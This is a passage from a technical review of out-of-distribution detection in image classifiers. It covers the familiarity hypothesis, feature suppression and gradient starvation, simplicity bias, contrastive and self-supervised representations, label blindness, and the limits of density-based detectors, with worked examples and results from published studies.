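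*MahaVar* (2026) uses the variance of an input's Mahalanobis distances to the different classes. The idea also works with ordinary distances in the example, which vary more for an average cat (0, 6.9 and 6.9 units from the three means) than for the flower (3.5, 4.1 and 4.4). Ben Ammar and colleagues built NECO on their finding about perpendicular representations. It measures how much of a representation's norm lies in the main directions of the training data.

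*BootOOD* (2025) points out that collapse gives the known classes similar norms, so an unusually small norm is evidence of a new input. It also criticises earlier methods for assuming that new inputs point in clearly different directions from known ones, an assumption that fails for the dog.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that detectors based on logits work mainly because new objects lack familiar features, rather than because the network detects anything new in them. Their detector uses the largest logit. When they trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for images of the other four classes.

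To check that the missing features belonged to the objects rather than the background, they used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with each object outlined. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and tested it on seven others. They blurred the objects in the familiar images to find which features responded to those objects. They then compared each new image's contributions to its top logit with the usual contributions for that class. In the image with the lowest top logit, object features that normally raise the logit accounted for a drop of 6.2. Object features that are normally inactive and lower the logit when active accounted for another 1.1, and the remaining object features for only 0.2.

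Across all 857 new images, the object features that normally raise the logit explained nearly all the variation in the score. In the images the detector rated least unusual, these features were more active than normal, as with the dog in the example.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- The largest logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance on new classes. It did on all five benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10. This is weak support for the hypothesis, since the Mahalanobis distance can also fail because irrelevant directions drown out the signal.
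- Hiding a familiar object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects lowered AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
- Training on extra classes should help, because the network learns more specific features. With 80 extra CIFAR-100 classes alongside the original ten, AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the detector still used only the ten original logits.

The hypothesis also implies that no threshold can catch a new object photographed next to a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all the expected features and the detector accepts the image. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects in an image first and scoring each one separately.

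### Drift towards a constant prediction

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar effect. As inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards one constant, the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this constant gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so ten equally common classes would get 10% each. The drift appeared on eight image and text datasets and with three loss functions.

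Kang and colleagues start their explanation with a single layer, which multiplies its input $\phi$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant bias. Training inputs lie mostly in the few directions to which $W$ responds strongly. More of an unfamiliar input's length lies in other directions, so $W\phi$ is smaller, and the signal shrinks further in later layers. Eventually the biases dominate, which alone produce roughly the constant prediction. Kang and colleagues measured both effects in trained networks. They also proved, for a simplified kind of deep ReLU network, that the final features shrink unless the representation keeps a large component along one particular direction in every layer.

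The same weights that discard new features can reveal a new input, because discarding those features leaves a weaker signal. Designers can use this effect to make a network abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each possible answer, which was 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The constant prediction is then −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, which favours abstaining, and the network did abstain more often as they added noise to the images.

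They also found exceptions. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to fool the network, produced larger representations than ordinary ones. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces gave higher ages when the images contained speckled noise, possibly because it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. Most of their tests used familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as rotated digits or sketches, so the results are only indirect evidence about inputs that fit no class.

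### Later tests of the familiarity hypothesis

Later experiments confirm that new inputs are harder to detect when they resemble known ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had more trouble rejecting other handwritten characters than rejecting noise. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls it a "familiarity trap" when a network confidently mistakes a new class for a similar known one. But almost any theory of detection would predict these results, so they don't favour this one.

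*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) presents a more serious challenge. A class's logit is a weighted sum of features, and many of the weights are close to zero because those features matter only for other classes. New inputs often activate these features unusually, but this hardly changes the logit. For one ImageNet class, the logit averaged 8.96 for real members and 8.14 for the new images that the network most confidently assigned to the class. A score that also compares the unweighted features with the class average separated the two groups better, at 0.65 against 0.37.

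So the representation can contain positive evidence of novelty that the logits don't reflect. But the network learned the features involved for its known classes, so this result also shows that a detector can notice a new object without any feature specific to it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also note that new inputs have smaller norms than known ones in some networks and larger norms in others, so new inputs do not always land near the centre.

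### Why the single-domain results look different

Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus as evidence that representations close to collapse harm detection, while Harun and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapse helps. The study's title links neural collapse with "improved" detection, which fits Harun and colleagues' reading better.

In both theories, though, the network drops features it doesn't need. Detection then depends on how strongly an out-of-scope input excites the features that remain, which varies from input to input. In the linear model of Yang and colleagues, an out-of-scope input lands on a training class because its class component is normal. Without that component, it would land halfway between the two classes, and a distance score would catch it.

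Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, provide a direct test of the type of input and the choice of score. They applied several detectors to the same network, trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. These are the values of FPR@95:

| Score | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.01% | 87.2% |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 31.3% | 42.1% |
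| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 44.3% |

The energy score flags nearly all handwritten digits as out of scope but misses most photographed house numbers, although neither belongs to the training classes. The house numbers apparently activate the class features, while the handwritten digits barely do.

Peng and colleagues attribute the distance scores' failures to collapse, which makes variation between classes so large that it masks small differences in other directions. Measuring nearest-neighbour distance separately in the main directions and in the rest, then rescaling both, reduced the error on digits from 31.3% to 2.3%. Masking explains the nearest-neighbour result well, but it doesn't explain why the Mahalanobis distance accepted all the digits, since that distance already rescales every direction.

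In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on a larger set of models. They used CLIP to sort the out-of-scope images into near, middle and far groups. For convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit worked best on near images, and scores based on the geometry of the representation became more competitive on farther ones. Fine-tuned vision transformers had collapsed much less. For them, the best scores in every group included those that measure how much of an input's representation lies outside the main directions of the training data.

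Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested whether the scores ranked similarly on models with similar collapse measurements. The correlations were between 0.37 and 0.70 and remained significant after controlling for performance on in-distribution images. Researchers could also use collapse measurements from one convolutional architecture to choose good detectors for another. For ImageNet models and vision transformers, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. These results show that collapse helps predict which score will work, but they don't show that it makes detection better or worse overall. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say that the associations may not be causal and leave experiments with controlled degrees of collapse to future work.

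The choice of layer also explains part of the disagreement. Harun and colleagues found their correlation across layers of the same network, while the single-domain results compare the last layers of networks trained on different datasets. A correlation within one network need not hold between networks, and the mixed results from different projectors suggest that this one doesn't always.

Training diversity is the most plausible remaining explanation, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The experiment with 80 extra classes shows that broader training can help, but it also used nine times as many images and tested only new classes from the same collection. Broader training may help because a foreign input is less likely to resemble a known class by chance when there are more classes. If the input lands in a random direction within the space of class means, its cosine with the nearest class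 mean averages about 0.65 for six classes and 0.25 for a hundred. Real inputs do not land in random directions, however. Also, none of these studies trains the same architecture on narrow and broad data with collapse held constant and then tests both networks on the same foreign images.

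## Feature suppression: how easy features keep others from being learned

The collapse theorem concerns features that are useless for the task, such as the strength of the stain in a tissue classifier. But a network can also fail to learn a useful feature if an easier one already predicts the label. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the network can recognise cows by the grass and never learn their shape. Researchers call this *feature suppression*. It can be worse for detection than the loss of a useless feature, because the network may not have learned the property a person would use to define the class.

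### Gradient starvation

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the input is $x = (3y,\, y)$. Either number predicts the label perfectly, but the first is three times as strong, which makes it easier to learn. A logistic model computes $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and minimises $\log(1+e^{-yf})$. For every training example, $yf$ has the same value, $m = 3w_1 + w_2$, so gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

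$$\Delta w_1 = 3\eta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \Delta w_2 = \eta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Here $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. Both updates contain it, so once the easy feature has made the model confident, the hard feature's weight almost stops growing. The table shows this for $\eta = 0.5$ and weights that start at zero, and compares it with a model that has only the hard feature.

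| Updates | Wrong-label probability, both features | Hard feature's weight, both features | Wrong-label probability, hard feature only | Hard feature's weight, hard feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.25 | 0.438 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.29 | 0.385 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.31 | 0.340 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.35 | 0.272 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.62 | 0.020 | 3.9 |

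The first update is the same in both models. After that, the gradient for the hard feature is nearly six times smaller when the easy feature is present. The hard feature's weight still grows slowly, so in this model the feature is weakened but not erased. Weight decay stops this growth. With a penalty of $0.005\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, the hard feature's weight settles at 0.52 with the easy feature and 3.36 without it.

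*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for a related case, in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) gave a general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength in two-class problems, when the network is wide enough to behave almost linearly in its weights.

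The easy feature does not even have to be fully reliable. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model with a reliable feature of strength $\beta_c$ and a misleading cue of strength $\beta_s$ that agrees with the label with probability $\alpha$. The model favours the cue when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$$

The two sides are proportional to the average gradients at the start of training. A cue that is right 90% of the time therefore starts with the larger average gradient if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the reliable feature.

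### Controlled experiments with easy and hard features

In 2020, two groups tested whether real networks behave this way. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, each shape always came in its own colour. The networks learned mainly colour when it was paired with shape, and mainly shape when it was paired with texture. In each case, they mainly learned the feature that a linear probe could decode more easily before training. In AlexNet, the other feature was sometimes harder to decode after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

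They then made the hard feature the more reliable one. The inputs were 32 binary digits. A single linear layer could compute the easy feature from half of them, while the hard feature was a nonlinear combination of the other half and matched the label 90% of the time. Once the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied on it instead. Probes could then barely decode the hard feature, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Probes could still decode single input digits with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept information about the digits but no longer combined them into the hard feature. A detector that uses such a representation might flag an input with an unusual component but miss an unusual combination of ordinary components.

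*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find solutions that use the simplest features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes with it. To test for the bias, they joined handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, so that every image in one class had a zero above a car and every image in the other had a one above a truck. The photographs alone were enough for 95.4% accuracy. But when Shah and colleagues shuffled the photographs among the test images, the logits of four standard networks hardly changed, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

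The bias persisted even when it reduced accuracy. On synthetic data, networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored complex ones that were always right. Shah and colleagues also proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on a complex feature stay close to their random starting values, which means the network never learns the feature, rather than learning it and then having it erased by training.

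An obvious weakness of these experiments is that they used semi-synthetic images. Researchers did so because features are hard to define in natural images, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) provides evidence from scientific images. On easy samples, its classifiers relied heavily on colour and coarse structure. On harder samples, the models for conventionally stained tissue shifted towards texture and fine detail, but those for infrared images shifted little or not at all.

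In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeated the digit-and-photograph experiment with a small fully connected network and found that it also relied on the digits. Training with Muon, a recent optimiser that strengthens the less prominent directions of each update, did not change this. Yunis then trained the network repeatedly from scratch, each time blocking the three strongest directions of every weight matrix from the earlier rounds. In late rounds, swapping the photographs raised the error above 60%, so the network had begun to use them.

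A linear probe trained on the middle layers to tell cars from trucks was 65.1% accurate for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for late rounds. The difference is small, and Yunis cautions that both figures are probably too high because the probe was large compared with the networks. The early networks may therefore have represented the photographs only slightly better than chance. The blocking method also stopped helping in larger image classifiers, where it did no better than combining ordinary networks trained from different random starts.

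More data can help a model learn a harder feature if the easier one is sometimes wrong. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, including the length of the model itself. Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time and a fully reliable feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the reliable feature gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut is always right in training, there are no errors to correct, and the reliable feature only adds length. By this account, more of the same data does not help a model learn a fully redundant feature.

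### Suppression in contrastive learning

Self-supervised training has no class labels, so one might expect it to keep more features. But contrastive learning, the form that matches two altered views of each image, has a similar problem. For the representation $z_i$ of one view and $z_j$ of its partner, the usual loss is

$$\ell_{i} = -\log \frac{e^{\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau}}$$

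where sim is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature, and the sum covers all the other views in the batch. This is a cross-entropy loss, so its gradient shrinks once any shared feature identifies the right partner. A batch of 512 images has 1,024 views, and picking one of them takes about 10 bits. If an easy feature supplies those bits, the encoder has little reason to learn anything else.

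Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets to test whether easy features keep others from being learned. In one, they added a random number to each photograph as extra image channels and kept it the same in both views. In another, they overlaid handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs. They found that a few bits of easy shared information could suppress other features or prevent the encoder from learning them. When an image contained two objects, the features of the larger one suppressed those of the smaller.

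Colour has the same effect in ordinary photographs, since two crops of one picture tend to have similar colours. The standard remedy is to recolour the views at random. Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it learns a given feature or suppresses it. They also identify a way to force the choice, which is to make all the candidate images share a feature such as shape. Shape then cannot identify the partner, so the encoder has to use something else, such as colour. For the same reason, a property that all the training images share does not help a contrastive encoder match views.

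Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, explain why training tends to settle on encoders with fewer features. They study a linear encoder $W$ on data with a class feature, such as cat or dog, and a subclass feature, such as fluffy or not. They begin with supervised contrastive learning, which matches images of the same class. Some encoders with the lowest possible loss still separate the subclasses on new data. But the one with the smallest weights satisfies

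$$\lVert W v_2 \rVert = 0$$

where $v_2$ is the direction of the subclass feature. No linear classifier can then identify the subclass better than by guessing. In their simulation, gradient descent first learned both features, and the four combinations of class and subclass were well separated at epoch 45. The subclasses then merged. Here training did erase a feature that the network had already learned, as it did in the odd-even experiment of Kleinman and colleagues.

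Xue and colleagues prove that, in unsupervised contrastive learning, the solution with the smallest weights suppresses features when the representation has too few dimensions or when the random alterations preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones. A larger representation or better alterations can therefore help. Combining the supervised and unsupervised losses avoids both problems in their model. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) adds that the temperature affects which features survive, and links suppression to the unexpectedly high similarity that CLIP gives some images with different content.

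### Retraining the last layer

A network's representation may contain a feature that its predictions don't use. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by keeping a trained encoder and fitting a new head on a small set of images in which a misleading cue from the original training data no longer predicted the label. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Retraining the head raised accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background from 74.9% to 92.9%. In a task with photographs of faces, where gender was a misleading cue for hair colour, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

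So the encoders had represented the birds and the hair colour well, but the original heads had given these features too little weight. However, the Waterbirds encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds. An ImageNet encoder with no training on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new head, while one trained on Waterbirds from scratch reached only 53.9%. Narrow training had preserved or improved features that came mostly from broad training. The face experiment is better evidence that a narrow task can teach the neglected feature, because an encoder trained from scratch reached 85.0%.

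The face data also contained some blond men, whose hair colour a network could not predict correctly from gender alone. Such exceptions keep the loss gradient large, which pushes the network to learn hair colour. Kirichenko and colleagues removed all exceptions in a version of Shah and colleagues' experiment. The upper half of each image was a zero or a one, and the lower half was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. Networks trained from scratch then had 0% accuracy on the worst group, but a new head could still classify the digits in the lower half with 99% accuracy.

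As a baseline for that result, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the upper halves alone. With a new head, this network classified the lower halves with an accuracy of 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained on complete images whose upper halves were always enough did about equally well for clothing and vehicles, so there is no sign that they had learned anything from the lower halves in those two datasets. When 1% of the training images were exceptions, the networks trained on complete images did better than the baseline on all three datasets.

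The baseline also shows that a feature with no label information can remain readable if the network can build it from features that helped with the task. The network was trained on digits and never on clothing, but its edge and stroke detectors were enough to tell coats from dresses. They were much less useful for telling cars from trucks. This baseline doesn't test active suppression, because the unused feature was absent during training. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, unused features that did vary during training became harder to read.

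Retraining the head also has limits when the feature is present but weak. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified only 21.4% of images by shape when shape and texture conflicted. A new head trained on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical images, a new head could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but remained susceptible to misleading cues.

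Retraining has the same drawback for detection as the oracle test, because the new head needs labelled examples that show which feature to use, and a developer may have none for out-of-scope inputs.

### Out-of-scope inputs that share the easy feature

Suppose the two-feature model receives the input $(3, -1)$. The input's easy feature is normal for class $+1$, but its hard feature has the opposite sign, and this combination never occurred in training. After 100 updates, the model gives this input a probability of 0.993 for class $+1$, compared with 0.998 for a genuine member. With any realistic amount of noise in the data, a detector could not reliably distinguish the two by softmax score. Shah and colleagues warn that detectors based on logits or softmax probabilities may fail for this reason.

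A distance score is more likely to detect out-of-scope inputs if the representation retains the hard feature, but the easy feature can still dominate the distances. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to report both an easy and a hard feature, the pattern of similarities between inputs was almost the same as in networks trained on the easy feature alone. Two inputs that differ only in the hard feature may therefore be close together in the representation even when a probe can tell them apart.

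Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell coloured digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using images in which the colour agreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time. They then showed it blank images that had only the colour. No label was correct, yet the entropy of the network's predictions was 0.00, which means complete confidence. They also trained a network using a penalty on the size of the logits, which reduces gradient starvation, instead of weight decay. This network still classified the blank images by colour, but with an entropy of 0.41, so a detector based on confidence would have had a signal to use.

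## Supervised and self-supervised features compared

If training on labels teaches a network too little about its inputs, one remedy is to train it on another task that needs no labels. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups found that such tasks improved detection of out-of-scope inputs, sometimes beyond what networks trained with labels achieved. Results were much worse in later tests that required finer distinctions.

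### The early case for self-supervision

In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a second head that predicts whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A network can often recognise a zebra by its stripes, but it needs the animal's shape to tell which way up it is. Their detector combines the classifier's confidence with the second head's errors on four rotated copies of the input. Its average AUROC over eight sets of out-of-scope images was 0.962, compared with 0.914 for maximum softmax probability. AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.989 on house numbers, but only from 0.872 to 0.909 on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training data.

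The extra task matters most when the training data have a single class. A classifier can't learn anything from a label that never changes, so a supervised detector has to use outside images as a second class. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested them on the other nine. A network that predicted rotations and small shifts averaged 0.901, while a supervised network averaged 0.873 even though it had also trained on a large collection of outside images.

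*Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens et al., 2020) reports that adding a contrastive loss to supervised training improved detection most for near-OOD classes. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) lists this method's AUROC as 0.929 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.898 for an ordinary classifier's softmax score, but the contrastive network was four times as wide.

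*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) uses rotation to make artificial outliers. Contrastive training pushes the representation of a rotated image away from that of the original, while a small extra head learns to predict the rotation. The basic score is the cosine similarity between an input and its nearest training example, multiplied by the norm of the input's representation, which contrastive training tends to increase for familiar images. The full score sums the results for all four rotations and includes the extra head's output.

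In the one-class CIFAR-10 test, CSI reached 0.943. Plain contrastive training scored 0.879, and treating rotated copies as the same image lowered this to 0.765. The choice of alteration therefore builds in an assumption about which differences matter. On a dataset of textures, which look much the same when rotated, treating rotated copies as outliers made detection worse than plain contrastive training, and treating noisy copies as outliers made it better.

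Sehwag and colleagues kept plain contrastive training and scored inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from the training images, treated as one cluster. Compared with a supervised ResNet-50 scored the same way, the self-supervised network did better on 15 of 23 pairs of in-scope and out-of-scope datasets, equally well on three and worse on five. But the choice of score put the supervised network at a disadvantage. With CIFAR-100 in scope and CIFAR-10 out of scope, the self-supervised network had an AUROC of 0.696 and the supervised one 0.553, while a supervised classifier's softmax score reached 0.780.

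The self-supervised network did worst on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures that belong to none of ImageNet's thousand classes. Its AUROC was 0.452, against 0.755 for the supervised network. Sehwag and colleagues then gave the detector one example from each ImageNet-O class and measured whether a new input lay closer to these examples or to the training data. AUROC rose to 0.894. The representation already contained much of the evidence needed to detect these pictures, although the examples may also have revealed differences in style between ImageNet-O and the training data.

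### Self-supervised encoders in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues' 2025 comparison includes pairs of networks that have the same architecture and ImageNet-1k training images and differ only in training method. One network in each pair learned with labels and the other with DINO, the self-supervised predecessor of DINOv2. The table gives FPR@95 for the softmax score, which requires a class head even on the self-supervised encoders.

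| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 77% | 66% | 70% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 80% | 68% | 64% |
| ViT-S/16, supervised | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| ViT-S/16, DINO | 76% | 61% | 73% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56% | 48% | 45% |

When models are trained on the same images, self-supervision has no consistent advantage over supervision. The large improvement comes with DINOv2, which was trained on far more images and is also a much bigger network, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of network size.

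The 2026 studies described earlier use this broader form of self-supervision, with a frozen DINOv2 or DINOv3 encoder instead of one trained on the narrow dataset.

### The label blindness theorem

Yang, Yu and Desell explain why self-supervised features may fail on new classes. Suppose an input has two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the self-supervised task, which they call the surrogate task, has an answer $y_s$ that depends only on $x_1$. If an encoder keeps everything it needs for that task and minimises the bottleneck loss $I(x;z) - \beta I(z;y_s)$, then

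$$I(x_2;z) = 0$$

Now let the class label $y$, which determines what is in scope, depend only on $x_2$. Then $I(y;z) = 0$, and no detector that reads $z$ can do better than guessing. Yang, Yu and Desell call this *label blindness*. The proof is the same as for domain feature collapse, except that the surrogate task replaces the label and the class features replace the domain features.

For example, suppose a collection contains circles, squares and triangles in four equally common colours, and colour is independent of shape. Circles and squares are in scope, and triangles are not. If the surrogate task is to report the colour, the smallest sufficient representation is the colour alone, which takes 2 bits. A red triangle then has the same representation as a red circle, so every detector has an AUROC of 0.5. Putting triangles in scope and leaving out squares doesn't help, because choosing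 images by shape leaves the mix of colours unchanged. Yang, Yu and Desell prove this step separately to show that a different choice of training classes wouldn't improve detection.

Like the collapse theorem, this one assumes full compression. Rotation prediction nearly meets the theorem's independence condition when the classes are facial expressions, since the mouth is below the eyes in an upright face whether the person is smiling or frowning. Contrastive learning doesn't meet it, because two views of one photograph usually show the same expression, which helps the encoder match them. Feature suppression is therefore a better explanation than this theorem when a contrastive encoder ignores expressions.

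### The adjacent OOD benchmark

To test for label blindness, Yang, Yu and Desell hold out a random quarter of the classes in a dataset, train on the rest, and check whether a detector can tell the two groups apart. They repeat this with three random splits. Their main datasets are photographs of 196 car models, 101 kinds of food, and faces with seven expressions. All the trained encoders are ResNet-50s.

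The comparison also includes two detectors that work differently. *Diffusion inpainting* covers parts of an image in a checkerboard pattern, fills them in with a generative model trained on in-scope images, and measures how far the result differs from the original. CLIPN, a ready-made model trained on images and their captions, compares each image with the names of the in-scope classes. The table gives AUROC, and for CLIPN it uses the best of three scores on each dataset.

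| Method | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, softmax | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 | 0.853 | 0.783 |
| Contrastive, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 | 0.776 | 0.702 |
| Contrastive, nearest neighbour | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 | 0.776 | 0.688 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.711 | 0.479 |
| Diffusion inpainting | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 | – | – |
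| CLIPN | 0.587 | 0.811 | 0.849 | – | – |

Methods trained without labels on the faces and cars perform close to chance. They do better on CIFAR-10, whose classes differ in ways that also help to tell individual photographs apart. Tack and colleagues supported this explanation by showing that a linear classifier identified the ten CIFAR-10 classes with about 90% accuracy from contrastive features learned without labels.

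CLIPN's results depend on what its captions described. Yang, Yu and Desell found that the captions often named a car's make and model, and that the pictures resembled those in the test. Pictures with the word "angry" in the caption often contained no face, and one showed a fist.

These results fit the theorem but do not confirm it, because Yang, Yu and Desell don't report a probe to show whether the representation lacks information about expressions or contains information that the distance score doesn't capture. They scored the rotation-trained networks by distances in the representation, whereas the original method used rotation errors. The car dataset has only about 8,000 training images, which they reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, so the self-supervised encoders may also have had too little to learn from. The supervised network was trained on the same images, but its labels directed training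 toward particular details.

### Why pairing different datasets hides the failure

The usual benchmarks take their out-of-scope images from another dataset. Suppose half of the triangles in the earlier example are purple, a colour that never occurred in training, and the encoder gives purple its own value. A detector can now catch every purple triangle, which raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.75, although the representation still contains nothing about shape. If all the triangles were purple, detection would be perfect.

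The same thing happened with the faces. The contrastive encoder with a nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.520 on unseen expressions. When Yang, Yu and Desell kept the faces in scope but used CIFAR-10 photographs as the out-of-scope inputs, its AUROC was 0.997. Tested only on those photographs, the detector would have looked almost perfect.

Differences in how image files are prepared can also make a test too easy. Tack and colleagues found that two popular sets of out-of-scope images, drawn from LSUN and ImageNet, contained artefacts from faulty resizing. After they resized the LSUN images correctly, the AUROC of a rotation-based detector fell from 0.892 to 0.777, and their own method's fell from 0.975 to 0.903.

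Whether the failure matters depends on the application. If the aim is to find any sign of disease, treating a new disease as a familiar one may be harmless. But a detector tested only on unrelated images gives little assurance to a doctor who needs to know that a disease is new. Yang, Yu and Desell point out that no dataset collected today can contain diseases that emerge later, so developers can't avoid such inputs by collecting data more carefully.

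### Opposite risks and the no-free-generalisation theorem

Supervised training can thus make a network lose its domain features, while a self-supervised task can leave out class features. Missing class features may be why DINOv2 did worse than the trained classifiers on new classes in the single-domain tests.

Combining both kinds of training reduces both risks. Tack and colleagues' method detected CIFAR-100 images on a CIFAR-10 network with an AUROC of 0.892 without class labels and 0.905 with them, compared with 0.858 for ordinary supervised training. Sehwag and colleagues used supervised contrastive learning, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from about 0.55 to 0.72 with CIFAR-100 in scope and CIFAR-10 out of scope.

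No combination covers every case, however. Federici and colleagues proved a general limit in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020), which Yang, Yu and Desell quote as the *no-free-generalisation theorem*. Let $z$ and $z'$ be two representations of $x$ with

$$I(x;z) > I(x;z')$$

Then there is always some label that $z$ helps to predict and $z'$ does not. In the shapes example, suppose $z$ records both colour and shape, and $z'$ records only colour. The label "triangle or not" can be predicted from $z$ but not from $z'$. Likewise, an encoder that kept only shape would fail on a label based on colour.

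The theorem applies to any encoder that discards information, whether or not it was trained with labels. A developer who compresses the input this way gives up the ability to detect some possible kinds of out-of-scope input. But the theorem only shows that some undetectable label exists. That label could be an arbitrary pattern in the pixel noise that nobody would want to detect, so the theorem doesn't predict failure on any particular task. The label blindness theorem is more specific because it identifies the features that the encoder loses.

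### Density models as an apparent escape

A generative model seems to avoid the problem, because it learns the distribution of whole images and has no class label or surrogate task to tell it which features to drop. Some generative models can calculate the density $p(x)$ of an input under the training distribution, and a detector could reject inputs with a low density. Li and colleagues argue that this answers a different question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ came from outside are

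$$\frac{P(\text{out}\mid x)}{P(\text{in}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid\text{out})}{p(x\mid\text{in})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{out})}{P(\text{in})}$$

The model supplies only $p(x\mid\text{in})$. The odds also depend on how common $x$ is among outside inputs.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. In-distribution inputs follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outside inputs follow $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. The ratio of the outside density to the inside density is $e^{2x-2}$. Inputs of −2 and 2 have the same in-distribution density, 0.054, so a density detector gives them the same score. But the ratio is 0.0025 at −2 and 7.4 at 2, so the odds that the input is from outside differ by a factor of about 3,000.

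Now suppose the detector uses the density of $\mathcal{N}(\mu,1)$ and we can choose $\mu$. Setting $\mu = 0$ describes the training data perfectly and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving $\mu$ towards minus infinity makes the fit terrible but raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible, because the detector then treats larger numbers as more unusual.

This detector works only because we know where the outside inputs lie. If they followed $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$ instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the exact density would still achieve 0.855. The example proves that a better density model need not be a better detector, but the exact density is still a sensible choice when we don't know which side the outside inputs will come from.

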